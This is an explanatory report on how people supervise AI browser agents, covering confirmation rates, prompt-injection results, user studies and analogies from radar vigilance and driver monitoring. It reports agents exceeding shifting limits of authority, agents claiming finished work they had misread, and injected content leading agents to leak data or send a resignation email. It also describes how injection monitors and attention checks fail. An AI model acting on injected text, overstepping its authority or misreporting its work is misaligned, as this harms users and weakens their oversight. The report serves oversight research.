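ChatGPT agent followed in July with an overall recall of 91.0%. OpenAI reports higher recall for critical actions, with 100% for completing financial transactions and editing permissions, and 99.9% for sending high-stakes messages. At 99.9%, a task with three such actions would have a missed confirmation about 0.3% of the time, again assuming independence. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because a large fraction of the apparent failures came from flaws in the test.

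OpenAI ran both versions of Operator through several of its July 2025 tests, so each row of this table compares three agents on one test. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for a confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
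| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resists attempts to leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resists attempts to make it fetch private data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was better than both versions of Operator at ignoring stray instructions, but it refused fewer account transfers than either, and it leaked data more often than the o3 version. The last three rows cover the model in the visual browser without OpenAI's other defences, on scenarios that came from deliberate attempts to break it, so they overstate the risk to an ordinary user. The first version of Operator scored 92% on confirmations in January and 90.8% in July, so a difference of a point or two between agents may come from the test.

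OpenAI also manually tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks where it was at high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake. The agent passed all eight, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%.

### Injections and false alarms in 2025

To test Operator against prompt injection, OpenAI collected 31 scenarios in which attacks had worked on older versions of the model. Operator was susceptible to 62% of them without protections, to 47% when OpenAI only added warnings to its instructions, and to 23% after OpenAI trained it to resist. When OpenAI reviewed these results by hand, it found only one truly concerning example, which a separate monitor caught. Susceptibility was 20% in the later o3 version.

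The monitor is a second model that checks the screen and pauses Operator when it detects a possible injection. It detected 99% of 77 attempts, missing one borderline example that did not work on Operator. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. The 99% may therefore partly reflect attacks the monitor had just been adjusted to catch.

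The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34%. That looks negligible until one considers a whole task. If false alarms are independent from one screen to the next, then for a task with 100 screens:

**chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − 46 ÷ 13,704)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 29%**

Consecutive screens often look alike, so false alarms probably come in clusters. They would then interrupt fewer tasks than if they were spread evenly, but would interrupt some tasks several times. A user at the screen can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but if the user is away, the task may stop early and make no progress until they return.

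Most of the monitor's alarms would be false if attacks were rare. With one attack in every 10,000 screens, it would raise about 34 false alarms for each real one.

### How error rates had changed by 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model behind dots. OpenAI tested the model in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales applications, and designed the tasks to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files. It then counted bad outcomes with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lower numbers are better.

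| Bad outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut bad outcomes by more than half for Sol but by only about 12% for Astra, because Astra made so few errors without it. The policy still prevented over a third of Astra's unauthorized transactions, but it produced no net reduction in data leaks. This fits the earlier argument that confirmations work best when there is a clear final step to hold back.

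These rates can't be compared with Operator's 5 serious errors in 100 tasks, because OpenAI designed the 2026 tasks to cause errors, while Operator's resembled ordinary requests. The comparison between Sol and Astra is sounder. In that comparison, the overall rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0% with the policy in place.

### Injection rates in 2026

Resistance to prompt injection has improved even more. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded with 3.77% of its injections against Sol and 0.21% against Astra. On a harder benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, where attackers get 15 attempts at each scenario, the success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. That benchmark also covers coding and other tools, so it doesn't measure browsing alone.

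An attacker who can try many times is much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The single-attempt figure better fits a user who visits one malicious page, while the 200-attempt figures better fit an attacker who can keep emailing the same inbox.

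Five months later, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on its Claude Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. On Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. Zero in 129 is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample, it would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2.3%. Real attackers also look for scenarios that a company didn't test.

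OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a successful injection in which an automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI designed the agent to ask before sending an email but doesn't say whether it asked in this case. High confirmation recall on ordinary tasks does not guarantee that an agent will still ask when an attacker is trying to prevent it.

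### Tests of an agent that works alone

Dots work for long periods without the user, so OpenAI tested them separately. In 100 runs, dots received 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 automated attacks, and OpenAI recorded no successful attacks. Human testers, however, found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It says the remaining known attacks typically need a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

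Dots had more trouble keeping track of what they were allowed to do. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user saying so. Dots moderately exceeded their authority in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. In some cases, they carried information from one task into an unrelated one. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, but the increase is a concern because the product is meant to run for weeks unsupervised.

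### Independent tests

Outside researchers report much lower success rates on some everyday tasks. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 153 tasks, such as making purchases and applying for jobs, on 144 live websites. They blocked the final request so that no order went through. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%.

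Failures in these tests were often harmless. Some websites blocked the agents as bots, and some agents refused the task or stopped before the last step. An agent that stops before pressing "Buy" fails the test, although many users would want it to stop there.

Newer models do better, but results depend heavily on the task. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes ShellBench, a test of 100 everyday jobs in which agents get short requests and have to work through untidy collections of emails, receipts and spreadsheets. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.5%. Across all 12 models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check. Some tasks contained planted malicious instructions, and the agents used other tools as well as browsers.

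The same model scored 98% in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. It saw the pages only through screenshots and acted only through clicks and keystrokes. The best agents evidently now have more trouble with vague requests, conflicting records and websites designed to block them than with operating a web page.

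Most of the remaining errors in the office tasks came from misreading the screen, and the agents usually still reported the work as done. A confirmation in the chat would repeat the misreading, so a user asked to approve £84 instead of £94 would see nothing wrong.

### No measurement of watch mode

OpenAI's recall figures measure how often the agent asks the user, not whether the user reads the question, notices a mistake and answers correctly. If a user approved everything, recall would still be 92%, but the questions would prevent no harm.

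OpenAI's system cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent don't report the equivalent of recall for watch mode, which is how often it took effect on the sites where it should have, or estimate how much harm it prevented. The nearest thing is a remark in the Operator card that the one injection that raised concern was "also covered by watch mode". This means that watch mode applied in that situation, not that a person was watching and stopped the attack.

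OpenAI later listed watch mode as a safeguard for the o3 version of Operator but did not measure it. The December 2025 post on Atlas gives no figure for it, and the parts of the GPT-6 Astra card on prompt injection, workplace errors and dots do not mention it. OpenAI seems to have introduced, extended and then dropped watch mode without publishing any evidence of how well it worked.

The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers could plant errors in a set of tasks, require half the participants to stay while letting the others leave, and measure how much harm each group failed to prevent. This would require human participants, though, which OpenAI doesn't need to measure whether an agent asks for confirmation.

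## Experiments with people supervising agents

Several research groups have asked people to supervise an agent that makes mistakes and counted how many of the mistakes they caught. None of these experiments had a rule that kept people at the screen. They measure how much people notice while watching, and that amount limits what watch mode could achieve.

### Supervising Operator on manipulative websites

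*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* reports the closest experiment, which included a condition modelled on Operator's watch mode. A dark pattern is a design that steers people into a choice they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. The researchers built 16 websites in the style of popular shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern. They recruited 22 adults for sessions of about an hour over Zoom, without telling them that the study was about dark patterns. Each participant did eight tasks by hand and supervised Operator on the other eight.

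Participants watched recordings of Operator, which they could pause, instead of supervising it live. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

In 10 of the 16 tasks, participants avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising Operator than when working by hand. They did worse in two and equally well in four, where everyone avoided it either way. The paper includes those four ties in its count of 14 improved tasks. Averaged over the tasks, 85% of participants avoided the dark pattern when supervising Operator, compared with 72% when working by hand.

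Much of this improvement probably came from Operator rather than the supervisors. In an earlier phase, the researchers ran Operator on the same websites with nobody supervising. It avoided 11 of the dark patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user at the other five.

| Dark pattern | Avoided by hand | Avoided while supervising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the 11 that Operator avoided alone | 90% | 98% |
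| A box already ticked to share data | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% |
| A demand for personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that looks compulsory but isn't | 40% | 25% |

In the first row, a supervisor had little left to catch. In the other five, Operator on its own would have stopped and waited for an answer, so a user who had walked away would not have been harmed, but supervisors caused harm by letting it continue. Three-quarters of them let it register an account that the task did not need. Each figure for a single dark pattern is based on only 10 to 12 people, so the true rates could be quite different.

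The study compared a supervised agent with a person working alone, so it did not isolate the benefit of watching. That would have required comparing the supervised agent with the same agent making the same mistakes unsupervised.

The supervisors mostly accepted what Operator did until something looked odd, such as Operator agreeing to terms without scrolling through them. They then often ended the task before it was finished, which protected them from tricks they hadn't spotted. When Operator prompted them for approval, such as before placing an order, they almost always examined the action and confirmed it.

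The set-up also made supervision easier than it would be at home. Participants could pause the recording, so they never had to keep up with a live agent. They were in a paid session on a video call, so they had little chance to wander off or read the news, the kinds of distraction watch mode is meant to guard against.

### Why a split screen divides attention

Operator and several other agents use a split screen. One panel describes what the agent is doing, and the other shows it clicking and typing in the browser. Both panels keep changing, and a user can follow only one at a time. While the user reads that the agent has found the electricity bill, the agent may already have moved on to the supplier's website. If the user watches the browser instead, they see the agent's clicks without the reasons for them.

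Eight of the 22 participants described switching back and forth between the panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why Operator had made a choice. One participant could only assume that Operator had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Working out the agent's reasons left them with less effort to spend on checking the page.

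Supervising also narrowed what people looked at, an effect the researchers call attentional tunneling. Four participants said they had looked only at the item Operator selected. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did by hand. On the electricity errand, someone who follows the agent into one email may miss a newer bill two lines above it in the inbox. Requiring the user to keep the page open would not fix this, because their attention would still follow the agent's actions.

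Participants also felt less in control. They were happy for Operator to fill in forms and search through settings, but they wanted to choose products and authorize spending themselves. They were frustrated when Operator picked one of several reasonable options without asking. The researchers suggest, but did not test, replacing the split screen with markings on the page that show what the agent has read and which options it considered.

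People's own habits also limit how well they supervise agents. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of attack to copies of real web pages, such as airline and health sites, and tested six agents and 39 people on the same tasks. In one attack, a pop-up privacy policy contained malicious commands and a false justification for collecting unrelated personal data. 38 of the 39 people consented to it. They were doing the tasks themselves, so the result doesn't measure how well people supervise agents, but someone who would click "accept" without reading has little reason to stop an agent that does the same.

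The same kind of attack worked 66% to 74% of the time on several of the agents, including ones built on GPT-4o and Claude. Newer models are much harder to mislead, but people probably don't read privacy policies any more closely than they did in 2025.

### Checking the record afterwards

A user who doesn't watch an agent work can still check its record afterward. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well this works with Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that keeps a written log and screenshots of each step. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents.

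In the first study, each participant had the agent do three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Leaving aside attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the results were as follows:

| Task | Wrong result |
| --- | --- |
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

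The errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. In the one failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket while the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one after the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment. Watch mode is meant to help users catch errors like this, but most participants said they would prefer to leave the agent running and come back later.

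In the second study, participants returned to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct, using one of three summaries. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three summaries, so the ranking is tentative.

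Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A user could easily make the same mistake with a bill, because "Searched the inbox, opened the bill, went to the supplier's site, paid" sounds reasonable even if the agent paid last month's bill. With a checklist that included "this is the most recent bill", the user would at least know what to look for.

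In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with links to the matching log entries and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary record for four and the new display for the other four.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
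| Confidence when they caught a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Working back from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new one only because they stopped rejecting correct answers by mistake. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The new display put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent assessed as met, and the researchers suspect that these marks reassured people even when the agent was mistaken.

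Reviewing an answer took about four minutes, less than most users would spend watching a whole run. But these tasks only involved looking up information, so an error caught late did no harm, whereas a mistaken payment caught late could.

### Activity, confidence and effective oversight

A watch mode that checks for inactivity assumes that an active user is a better supervisor than an inactive one. The best evidence on this comes from programming, not browsing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. They distinguish three things that are easy to confuse:

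- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work.
- **Behavioral oversight** is what they visibly did to check it, such as running a test or rereading the requirements.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the error.

Each participant did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect that passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

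One silent defect was in the agent's code for adding up a member's charges, which ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the other attempts failed:

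| How far participants got | Attempts, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26, plus 2 by another route |

Very few participants did nothing. The most common failure was checking something irrelevant, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. Five others had the relevant evidence in front of them but didn't see what it meant. Someone supervising the electricity payment could similarly scroll through the page and reread the total without comparing the account number with an old bill. Software that detects mouse movements would classify this user as fully engaged.

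Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 rated attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results halfway through the study did not make their confidence more accurate, although they fixed more defects afterwards (51%, up from 28%). Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other generally said they had checked more thoroughly on the one they fixed.

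The finding most relevant to watch mode is that participants spent 62% of the task without typing when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They also took nearly twice as long when they fixed it, at 10.8 minutes instead of 5.8. The researchers think participants may have spent the pauses reading and reasoning. If supervising a browser is similar, an inactivity timer could interrupt the most careful users, because it can't distinguish someone who spends two minutes reading a supplier's terms without touching the mouse from someone who has left the computer.

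Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence, but it is discouraging for a product where dozens of correct runs may separate two errors.

Supervising a browser agent could be harder than checking code, because the agent moves on to the next page, while finished code doesn't change and the participant can test it. But it might also be easier, since more people know what their electricity bill should look like than can find a flaw in a Python function. Even among these participants, who all knew some Python, self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%.

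These results are a rough check on the earlier illustrative figures for the value of watching, which gave a 42% chance that the user is attending and recognises the error. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 39% of the silent defects, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants caught 54% of the wrong answers. Both groups had little else to do during the study, and neither had to stop an agent in time. A distracted user at home would probably do worse on equally well-hidden errors, though many real errors are easier to see.

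### Approving each step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested an agent that waits for approval before every action, so it can't get ahead of its user. The study had 248 participants and used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time, using simulated tools rather than a real browser. The six tasks included exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a flight.

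He and colleagues varied whether participants could edit the plan and, separately, whether they had to review each action before the assistant carried it out. Participants who reviewed actions could approve each one, give feedback or choose a different action. For the others, the assistant ran the plan automatically.

| | Assistant acts automatically | User reviews each action |
| --- | --- | --- |
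| Plan left as it was | 54% correct | 53% correct |
| User can edit the plan | 47% correct | 56% correct |

None of these differences in the average was statistically significant, even though 114 of the 124 people who reviewed actions changed at least one. People who took part in both stages reported a higher mental workload.

The averages combine opposite effects on different tasks. When the assistant planned a trip to Japan, it often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and having people review each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. But on simple tasks where the original plan was perfect, people who edited it tended to make it worse. Human involvement helped when people could recognise an error and had the means to correct it.

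The currency task shows how someone who approves every step can still miss an omission. The user wanted two exchanges, but the assistant's plan put both into one step, and the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so one exchange never happened. Participants who reviewed each action but could not edit the plan were unable to fix this. They could have noticed that an exchange was missing, although each action they approved was fine by itself. Going by the published trust scores, 56% of them trusted the result anyway, compared with 52% of those who had let the assistant run without reviewing its actions.

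A watching user faces the same difficulty. If someone asks an agent to pay two electricity bills and it pays one correctly but skips the other, nothing on the screen looks wrong at any moment.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, in which 48 participants supervised an agent on live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how users delegated work and how closely they were involved. The strategy affected how often participants encountered a problematic action more reliably than whether they corrected it once it was visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally large increase in successful interventions.

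Participants said their decision to step in depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgment. Watch mode signals this need when it alerts the user that the agent has reached a sensitive site. But the alert covers the whole visit, whereas a well-timed confirmation would single out the moment when the agent attaches the wrong file to an email.

### A direct test of watch mode

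No published experiment seems to compare people who must stay while the agent works with people who may leave. For example, *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gave 20 computer science students a general-purpose agent and tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility, but it examined how much they trusted the agent and how much control they wanted.

The two-group test suggested earlier would be more useful with a third group. Researchers would assign people at random, and all three groups would use the same agent and confirmations.

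| Group | Rule on sensitive sites | Similar product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free to leave | The agent continues and asks before consequential actions | OpenAI's cloud browser |
| Advised to stay | The same, with a message recommending that the user watch | Chrome auto browse |
| Required to stay | The same, but the agent pauses if the user leaves the page or is inactive for a minute | Operator |

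The middle group matters because Google and Anthropic rely on advice. If advice worked as well as a pause, nobody would need the pause.

Participants should use the agent at home, on their own computers, with their phones beside them. The researchers could give them test accounts for email, shopping and banking, with a small balance that participants keep if nothing goes wrong. Each person would do perhaps 20 tasks over two weeks, and the agent would make a planted error in only one of them. A higher rate would teach people to expect errors. A one-hour session could miss approval fatigue, which both Perplexity and Anthropic identify as a core weakness of confirmations, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

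The planted errors should include some that a confirmation can catch, such as a wrong amount, and some that it can't, such as private details typed into a search box. Others could result from an instruction injected into an email. Some should be serious but look ordinary. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied 73 experienced users in *Babysitting AI Agents* and found that the failures users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

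The number of participants depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. With the earlier illustrative figures, users prevent 7% of the harm without the rule and 21% with it. Treating these as the shares of planted errors that each group stops, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives:

**people per group = 7.84 × (0.07 × 0.93 + 0.21 × 0.79) ÷ (0.21 − 0.07)² ≈ 93**

The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. Three groups of 93 make 279 people, slightly more than the 248 in He and colleagues' study. If the rule prevented only 14% of the errors instead of 21%, each group would need about 297. Comparing the kinds of error separately would also take more people.

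Researchers should record more than the number of errors people stop. They should note when each person first saw the error and when they stepped in, to separate failures of recognition from late interventions. They should occasionally ask participants what the agent has just done, to measure attention as well as presence. They should also record how many correct actions people stopped and how much time they spent supervising.

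The number of finished tasks also matters, because an agent that pauses whenever its user leaves will do less work and so make fewer mistakes. If the group required to use watch mode suffered half as much harm but finished half as many tasks, the harm per finished task would be the same in both groups. Watch mode would then have reduced harm only by making people use the agent less.

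## What experiments on monitoring, driving and security warnings add

Without a direct test of watch mode, the nearest evidence comes from older research on people who watched radar screens, supervised partly automated cars or answered security warnings in their browsers. The radar and driving studies mostly suggest that systems should not rely on a watching user. Prompts look more promising in the browser research, provided they are rare and well designed.

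### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British aircrew watched radar screens for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the Clock Test. People spent two hours watching a pointer that moved in regular steps, and had to report the occasional double step.

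*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies Press book chapter on attention in tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the full decline occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

OpenAI said a ChatGPT agent task usually takes 5 to 30 minutes, which is long enough for much of this decline to occur. The decline is fairly small, though. If users recognised 10% fewer errors, the illustrative estimate of the share of harm that watching prevents would fall from 21% to about 19%.

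The rarity of errors is probably a bigger problem, because people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. A user who watches one ten-minute task a day would encounter a serious error every 20 days on average at Operator's original rate of about 5 in 100 tasks, and every 200 days at a rate of 5 in 1,000. An agent's wrong click is also brief, could appear anywhere on the display, and occurs among many harmless events that go by quickly. Each of these conditions makes people miss more signals.

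People sometimes see a signal but don't report it. In many of the experiments that National Academies Press reviews, observers could still tell signals from other events late in the session, but they had become less willing to report them, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. Similarly, a user who has seen 50 correct payments might notice an unfamiliar company name and assume that the agent has a reason for it. Keeping that user at the screen would not help, because they have already seen the error.

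Web pages are more complex than a moving pointer, and results for complex tasks conflict. In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. In another, people monitored three displays, and their performance fell from the first signal onward. So it is hard to predict how quickly attention would fade in someone looking at their own bank statements.

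One finding supports a rule like watch mode. Researchers improved performance on visual tasks by preventing observers from looking away from the display. Watch mode keeps the page in front of the user, but the user can still look at something else.

### Reliable automation and a second task

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either high or low, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

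After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse at catching its failures. The researchers called this automation-induced complacency. An agent that does the same errands equally well every week resembles the constant system.

Another result from the experiment is more favourable to watch mode. When participants only had to monitor the system, they caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The harm seems to come from doing other work while monitoring automation whose reliability stays constant. Pausing the agent when the user opens another tab removes one distraction, but the user may still be using a phone, talking to someone or cooking.

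In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) saw a contradiction in installing machines because they do a job better than people, then asking people to check them. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible" because nobody can watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's 10% decline does not justify so strong a claim. Her more practical observations apply well to agents.

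Industrial plants sometimes made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An agent's maker might similarly have the user retype the amount before each payment, but an inattentive user can copy £90 or £400 without noticing which it is.

Another concerns people who step in without having followed the process. Bainbridge described operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A user who returns from another room to approve a payment hasn't had that preparation. Watching the agent provides it, and a confirmation can provide part of it by showing what the user missed, such as which email the bill came from.

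Training might also help, because people who first practise with frequent signals detect more of them when signals become rare. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a working computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it, but she saw simulators as a way to give people experience of rare events. An agent's maker could offer a practice run in a fake bank account, with a few errors for the user to find.

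### Steering-wheel sensors, gaze cameras and active tabs

Drivers of partly automated cars have a job much like that of a user in watch mode. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Some cars monitor the driver with a sensor that detects small turning forces on the steering wheel, and others with a camera that tracks where the driver is looking.

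In *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), the American motoring organization AAA tested two cars that monitor drivers with cameras and two that use steering-wheel sensors. On a California toll road, researchers pretended to be distracted for ten minutes at a time, for example by looking down with their hands off the wheel. The cars with cameras issued an alert about 50 seconds sooner, or about 0.9 miles sooner at 65 mph. When the researchers tried to fool the systems, they could ignore the road for more than five minutes in the cars with steering-wheel sensors and more than two minutes in the cars with cameras. Because AAA tested only two models of each kind, other differences between the cars may explain part of the gap.

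IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes what ordinary drivers did over a month, whereas AAA's drivers were acting. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, and MIT studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. The participants drove a Tesla that relied on a steering-wheel sensor. Over about 12,000 miles with the automation on, they triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

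Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Many drivers had learned how long they had before a reminder escalated, and they nudged the wheel in time. David Harkey, the institute's president, said drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". Around these reminders, drivers also looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than they had at first.

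An inactivity timer could lead users to form the same habit with a mouse. The Tesla study also found the opposite error, with about half the warnings coming when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. An inactivity timer could likewise warn a user who is reading carefully, as the coding experiment suggested.

In a companion study, IIHS lent 29 people Volvos that also required hands on the wheel. The drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than when driving unassisted. Two of the three groups grew more distracted during the month. The third did not, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

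Gaze cameras can also fail to catch a distracted driver. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, covers two 2024 crashes that killed three people. Both involved Fords with gaze cameras. In San Antonio, the driver spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the car's central screen. He glanced at the road three times, for 0.4 seconds or less, and each glance reset the timer for the next alert. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using a phone that she held in line with the road. When investigators recreated her position with another driver, the system recorded a look at the phone as a look through the windshield. Alcohol and speeding contributed to the Philadelphia crash, so a better camera might not have prevented it.

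| Check | What it detects | How an inattentive person can satisfy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering-wheel sensor | A small turning force | Nudge the wheel from time to time |
| Gaze camera | The direction of the eyes or head | Glance up briefly, or hold a phone in line with the road |
| Recent input | Mouse or keyboard activity | Move the mouse from time to time |
| Active tab | Whether the page is in front | Leave the page open and look at a phone |

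The active-tab check is the weakest of the four because the user can satisfy it by doing nothing. A webcam could track the user's gaze, but many people would dislike having a camera on them while they bank. Gaze tracking also would not show whether someone looking at an amount had compared it with the bill.

### Time to intervene

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. It defined takeover time as the time between an alert or a visible hazard and the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds.

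Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time, while a hands-free visual task added 0.29 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. They also responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert, although few experiments compared the two. An agent that needs its user would therefore do better to vibrate the user's phone than to show a banner in a browser tab.

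If an agent acts every two seconds and opens the wrong account, a user who needs 2.72 seconds to react will be too late to stop the next click. Even this reaction time is optimistic, because in 93% of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the car alerted the driver to take over, while a user in watch mode usually has to recognise the error unaided. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted.

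None of this applies when the agent waits at a login page or a confirmation, because the user can take ten seconds or ten minutes. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over when the hazard was further off. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they used the extra time to assess the situation, for example by checking their mirrors. Some of the experiments found that drivers who had to react very quickly braked or steered dangerously. The researchers therefore recommend giving drivers enough time instead of aiming for the fastest takeover.

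Carmakers can do this only up to a point, because a car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard. Tesla's system stopped the car only after a series of warnings had failed. Bainbridge thought a process should shut down automatically when that is simple and cheap, and contrasted this with an aircraft in flight. A browser agent can usually stop between two clicks with almost no disruption.

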